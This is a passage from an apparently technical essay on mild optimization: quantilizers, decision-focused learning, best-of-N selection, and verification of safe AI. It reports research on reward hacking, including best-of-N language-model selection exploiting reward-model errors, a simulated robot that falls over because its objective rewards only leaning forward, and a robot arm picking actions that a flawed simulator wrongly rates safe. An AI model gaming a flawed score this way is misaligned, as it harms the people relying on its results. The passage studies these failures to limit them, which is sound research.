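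Fitted Q-evaluation alone had lower regret than the best ranking-trained twin on three of the six control tasks, so fitted Q-evaluation may be enough if only the choice matters. But the twin lets a doctor inspect a treatment's simulated course and reject it if it is implausible. The ranking loss requires only that the differences between simulated values have the right sign, not that the values are accurate, so it doesn't directly reduce disappointment.

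In all of these tests, the twin ranked a short list of policies supplied to it. A planner that searches a world model for the best policy considers far more policies, and it can find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about states missing from the records. To prevent this, MOReL and MOPO, two methods for learning from fixed records, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The penalty keeps the planner closer to states in the records, but it also makes good policies that leave those states look worse than they are.

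## Does decision-focused learning weaken the case for mild optimization?

Decision-focused learning weakens the case for mild optimization when the main risk is an error in a predicted cost, because training on past costs can correct that error. Decision-focused learning doesn't help when a plan causes harm that the recorded costs leave out. Better predictions can even lead the optimizer to such a plan more often.

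### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, described it in the announcement *New paper* (2015) as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any plan that meets a minimum standard. The most extreme plan usually meets the standard too, so satisficing alone doesn't rule it out.

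A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ of actions that people trust, such as the routes that experienced drivers take. It ranks these actions by modeled value and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. Actions in the top fraction keep their relative frequencies, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks action $a$, and let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the average harm from that action that the model doesn't include. Then

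$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a).$$

Suppose that taking a shortcut past a hospital blocks the ambulance entrance, and that experienced drivers take it on one trip in a million. The company records only travel times, so neither the model nor the optimizer has any information about the ambulances. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer takes the shortcut on at most one trip in 10,000, a limit it reaches if the shortcut is always among the top 1% of routes. For a company with 10,000 trips a year, that means up to one blocked entrance a year, compared with one a century for the drivers. An exact optimizer takes the shortcut on every trip if it has the shortest predicted time.

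The guarantee covers one decision at a time, but some harms arise only from a combination of decisions. Suppose two vans block a narrow lane if they enter it from opposite ends. If each driver independently enters it on 1 trip in 1,000, both do so 1 time in a million. Two separate quantilizers with $q = 0.01$ can raise each driver's probability to 1 in 10, and the probability of a blocked lane to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the base rate. Drawing both routes together from the top 1% of pairs would restore the limit of 100 times, but the company would then have to plan all its vans jointly.

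### What mildness costs

Suppose the true values of plans are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's errors are normal and independent of the true values. A maximizer takes the plan with the highest modeled value out of 1,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ draws from the top 1% of the distribution the plans come from. Higher values are better, so disappointment is modeled value minus realized value.

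| Error variance | Maximizer: true value | Maximizer: disappointment | Quantilizer: true value | Quantilizer: disappointment | Price of mildness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 2.38 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The better model cuts the maximizer's disappointment by more than two thirds, but it raises the true value lost through mild optimization from 0.41 to 0.52. When a model distinguishes well between plans, passing over its top plan gives up more true value. The loss is 18% of the maximizer's true value in both rows.

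The top-ranked plan is the best choice in both rows, even though its modeled value is too high. Plans with higher modeled values also have higher true values on average, so the overestimate alone is no reason to pick a lower-ranked plan. Bayesian shrinkage can correct the overestimate without changing the choice. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, a plan may rank first mostly because of error, and the quantilizer can then do better.

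### The argument for taking the modeled optimum

If decision-focused training achieves low regret on new cases, the optimizer's choices are close to the best available by the recorded costs, so a milder rule could do little to reduce those costs further.

Some tasks also need plans that are very close to optimal. Suppose a van passes 20 junctions with two roads to choose from at each, and every wrong choice adds 2 minutes. If the base distribution picks roads at random, the van loses 20 minutes on average. With a perfect model, the exact optimizer loses no time, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ still gets about four junctions wrong and loses 8.5 minutes on average, because only about one plan in a million is right at every junction.

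A better base distribution removes this loss. If experienced drivers pick the right road 95% of the time at each junction, 36% of their trips are perfect. The top 1% contains only perfect trips, so the quantilizer loses nothing either. Mild optimization therefore worsens results mainly when good plans are very rare among the trusted ones. A company that wants plans much better than any its drivers have produced can't get them from a quantilizer with a moderate $q$.

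### How mild should the rule be?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem as a guarantee on total value. If $U$ is the value that the objective includes and $k$ is the average hidden harm under the base distribution, the quantilizer's total value is on average at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}[U(a)] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

A smaller $q$ raises both the first term and the possible harm. In the normal example, the formula gives a best $q$ for each combination of model error and hidden harm.

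| Error variance | Average hidden harm, $k$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.6% | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.9% | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.45% | 1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.36% | 2.40 |

The better model makes a slightly smaller $q$ worthwhile, while a tenfold reduction in hidden harm changes the best $q$ by a factor of about eight. Better predictions are still valuable because they raise the guaranteed value in both cases. But the choice of how mild to be depends much more on how often the trusted actions cause harm that nobody records.

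$k$ is hard to estimate for the same reason that the harm is hidden. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition for assuming that $k$ is small: a teacher may forget to mention some possible mistakes, but shouldn't leave out the ones they often make themselves. This is plausible for a driver's routes, where a serious harm would eventually lead to complaints, but less so for harms that build up slowly or affect people who can't complain.

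### Harm that the records leave out

Suppose the hospital shortcut is one minute faster than the best ordinary route. If the forecast of that difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the optimizer picks the shortcut on 69% of trips. If training reduces the standard deviation to half a minute, that rises to 98%. The van then blocks the ambulance entrance more often, but regret falls because it counts only travel time.

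Once the company knows about the problem, it can forbid or penalize the shortcut, and decision-focused training then works as usual. Mild optimization is meant for harms that nobody has thought to list.

The quantilizer's guarantee above also assumes that everything missing from the objective is harmful or neutral. Suppose instead that half of the drivers' trips have an unrecorded benefit of 1 and the other half an unrecorded harm of 1. These average to zero across the base distribution, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might keep exactly the harmful half. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where unrecorded benefits are at most $c$ per action, but the guarantee then falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$, which is 99 when $c = 1$ and $q = 0.01$. If unrecorded benefits have no upper limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

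If the harm has a limit but the benefit doesn't, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. For example, when the worst possible hidden harm is a parking ticket, it makes sense to take the fastest route and pay the occasional fine.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately incomplete objectives. In one, the player controls a one-legged robot that should hop forward, but the objective rewards only leaning forward, so a maximizer learns to fall over. The quantilizers imitated the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed objective. They did better than the maximizer in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated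 the ideal rule and learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so the theory may describe them poorly.

### Can anyone trust the modeled value?

Low regret also doesn't show that the modeled value is right, so a company can't use it to decide whether a plan is worth carrying out. With a quantilizer, if the predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average over the base distribution, the average disappointment is at most $\varepsilon/q$, by the same argument as for harm. For example, with an average error of 0.2 minutes and $q = 0.1$, the van arrives at most 2 minutes later than predicted on average. An exact optimizer has no comparable bound, because it may pick a route that drivers almost never take and whose forecast is badly wrong.

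This limit depends on accurate forecasts for all the trusted actions. Decision-focused training may reduce that accuracy, as SPO+ did in the DiDi test. A company that wants a limit on disappointment from a quantilizer may therefore be better off with prediction-focused training, or with a mixed loss that keeps the forecasts accurate.

The bound also gives partial protection in unfamiliar conditions. If the base distribution consists of actions in the records, a quantilizer rarely takes actions the model has no data on. But it has no protection against a change in the world that makes familiar actions harmful, such as a flood on a popular road.

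### Selecting answers with an imperfect score

Most recent experiments on mild rules use language models. One popular method, best-of-$N$, generates $N$ answers to a question, scores them with a reward model that predicts their quality, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model corresponds to the predictor, and choosing the top answer corresponds to the optimizer.

Best-of-$N$ is itself fairly mild. No answer can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the language model, so best-of-100 has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. With normally distributed scores, the quantilizer averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and best-of-100 averages 2.51, but the quantilizer has to generate many more answers to find out where the top 1% begins.

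As $N$ grows, the limit loosens and quality can fall. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the training labels were noisy, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-$N$ got worse once $N$ exceeded 16. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) attribute such declines to the reward model's errors on unusual answers. They prove that best-of-$N$ eventually gets worse as $N$ grows, and propose a rule that penalizes straying far from the language model's usual answers. On grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-$N$ but didn't fall under their rule.

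A rule can avoid a decline without reaching a higher peak. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ mostly did better than Huang and colleagues' rule, or did as well with fewer answers. They study a different goal, the probability that the chosen answer beats a random one from the language model, and derive a rule that is in effect a quantilizer. It generates $N$ answers and picks one at random from the top fraction $1/M$. The loss from reward hacking (picking answers that exploit errors in the score) then depends on $M$ and no longer grows with $N$.

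Their argument also shows how a better model changes the best degree of mildness. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, ignoring ties. With enough generated answers, the chosen answer beats a random one with a probability of at least about

$$1 - \frac{1}{2M} - M\varepsilon.$$

If the reward model misranks one pair in 1,000, the best choice is $M \approx 22$, or the top 4.5%, and the guaranteed win rate is 95.5%. If it makes a quarter as many errors, misranking one pair in 4,000, the best choice is about half that fraction, the top 2.2%. If it misranks a quarter of all pairs, the guarantee is useless because it is below the 50% that a random answer achieves. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-$N$ to remain dominant where a decline at large $N$ is acceptable, since their rule also needs tuning.

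#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) change the score but still pick the highest-scoring answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. In one of their examples, a long but wrong solution to a word problem ranked first out of 1,000 by the original score and 996th after the penalty.

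The table shows accuracy at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$. The small network was trained only on answers to the grade-school problems.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder math | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

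On the grade-school problems, the penalty raised the peak and nearly removed the decline. On the other two sets, the reward model was so unreliable that picking the most familiar answer worked better than any use of its scores. All the answers came from one small language model. Familiar answers also tended to follow the requested format, which probably explains part of the benefit.

#### When the error is in a common action

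Mild optimization rules rely on the base distribution being mostly sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which every probability is known exactly. When the score overrates rare, bad outputs, stronger selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10, so it is better to stop early. If the overrated bad output is already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start, and the best rule is not to select at all.

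*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-$N$ and similar rules, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's method, HedgeTune, uses examples with both predicted and true scores to find the best strength, and the search is simple because there is at most one turning point. But the true scores cover only the qualities someone has measured. If stronger selection also increases some unmeasured harm, HedgeTune will choose a rule that is too strong.

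### Robots choosing among simulated actions

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a simulated robot arm that handles objects near obstacles and human hands. At each step, a fixed control model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulation predicts what each sequence would do and scores it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to this second simulation, such as making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

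Over 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulations, and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Violations of the safety rules fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed simulations and to 4.5% with the perfect one. Selection therefore helped on average, but the simulation errors removed most of the safety benefit. Selection made results worse on some tasks. In one, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Each of those two figures comes from only ten runs, and the team picked that task because it showed the problem clearly.

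With more candidates, the arm more often took actions that the flawed simulation wrongly predicted to be safe. In one analysis of the same recorded decisions, the number of these actions rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, even though the rule rejected every action with a predicted violation. A filter that uses the same simulation can't catch these actions, just as low modeled cost can't reveal a harm that the model leaves out.

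The team also tried soft selection, which draws a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance. For each type of error, the table compares taking the top candidate with using the soft-selection setting the team highlights for that error. Both methods choose from 75 candidates.

| Error in the simulation | Top candidate: safe completion | Top candidate: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
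|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection did better in every row, but the evidence is modest. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a gain of about four points is roughly 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. The team tried four settings, and the best one depended on the type of error. A robot's owner would have to choose a setting without knowing which error the simulation has.

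### Training the predictor for a mild rule

A company can use both decision-focused training and a mild rule, but it should train the predictor for the rule that will make the decisions. Suppose four routes take 10, 12, 14 and 30 minutes and drivers use them equally often. An exact optimizer chooses the route with the lowest forecast, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks at random from the two lowest.

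| True times, in order of forecast | Exact optimizer | Quantilizer, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 30 | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 12, 10, 14, 30 | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10, 30, 12, 14 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

The last forecast has zero regret with the exact optimizer, so ordinary decision-focused training doesn't penalize it, but with the quantilizer it adds 9 minutes to the average trip. The forecast in the second row leads the exact optimizer to a worse choice but is as good as a perfect forecast for the quantilizer, which depends only on which options are in the top half.

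A quantilizer's choices jump when an action crosses that boundary, so training on its realized value would again run into flat regions. Soft selection avoids them. If candidate $i$ has predicted value $\hat{v}_i$ and recorded value $v_i$, and the rule picks it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\beta \hat{v}_i}$, then the average recorded value changes with the prediction at the rate

$$\beta\, p_i\, (v_i - \bar{v}),$$

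where $\bar{v}$ is the average recorded value under the current rule. Training raises the prediction for a candidate that does better than this average and lowers it for one that does worse. Keeping the noise in Berthet and colleagues' optimizer after training would also give a mild rule, and it would remove the mismatch between training and use.

Khattar and colleagues tested something close to this. They adjusted the weights on the safety and progress scores to maximize the true short-term reward of the selected action, then used soft selection with the new weights. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completions on the hardest tasks near people rose from 34 to 43 out of 50, and runs with violations fell from 6 to 2. Across all 57 held-out tasks with the same error, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both measures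 worse.

The adjustment changed only two numbers, which were fitted on three tasks for each error in the arm's response. The new weights also changed how strongly the rule favored high scores, so the results don't isolate the effect of training for decisions. A clearer test would train whole predictors separately for accuracy, for the exact optimizer and for the mild rule. It would then use each predictor with both rules and measure a harm that none of the training losses included.

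Even a predictor trained for a quantilizer learns only from recorded value. If the company also let training choose $q$, training would push $q$ toward zero whenever the top-ranked actions had the highest recorded value, as they do in the normal example. The company therefore has to set $q$ separately, using what it knows about how often the trusted actions cause unrecorded harm.

### What a verifier would need

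Some researchers want proof that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Decision-focused training doesn't ensure either. In the $x^2$ example, the zero-regret line with slope 2 predicts a travel time of zero at $x = 0.5$, but the trip takes 15 minutes. A verifier that relied on this line would approve the trip under a ten-minute limit. It would need an upper bound on the travel time and evidence that the bound holds for the plans the optimizer might choose. Accurate predictions wouldn't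 be enough either, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the execution of a plan, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning simplified world models whose error can be measured, and a verifier could add that error to its safety margin. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the harms in the specification, so a verifier that checked only travel times would still approve the hospital shortcut.
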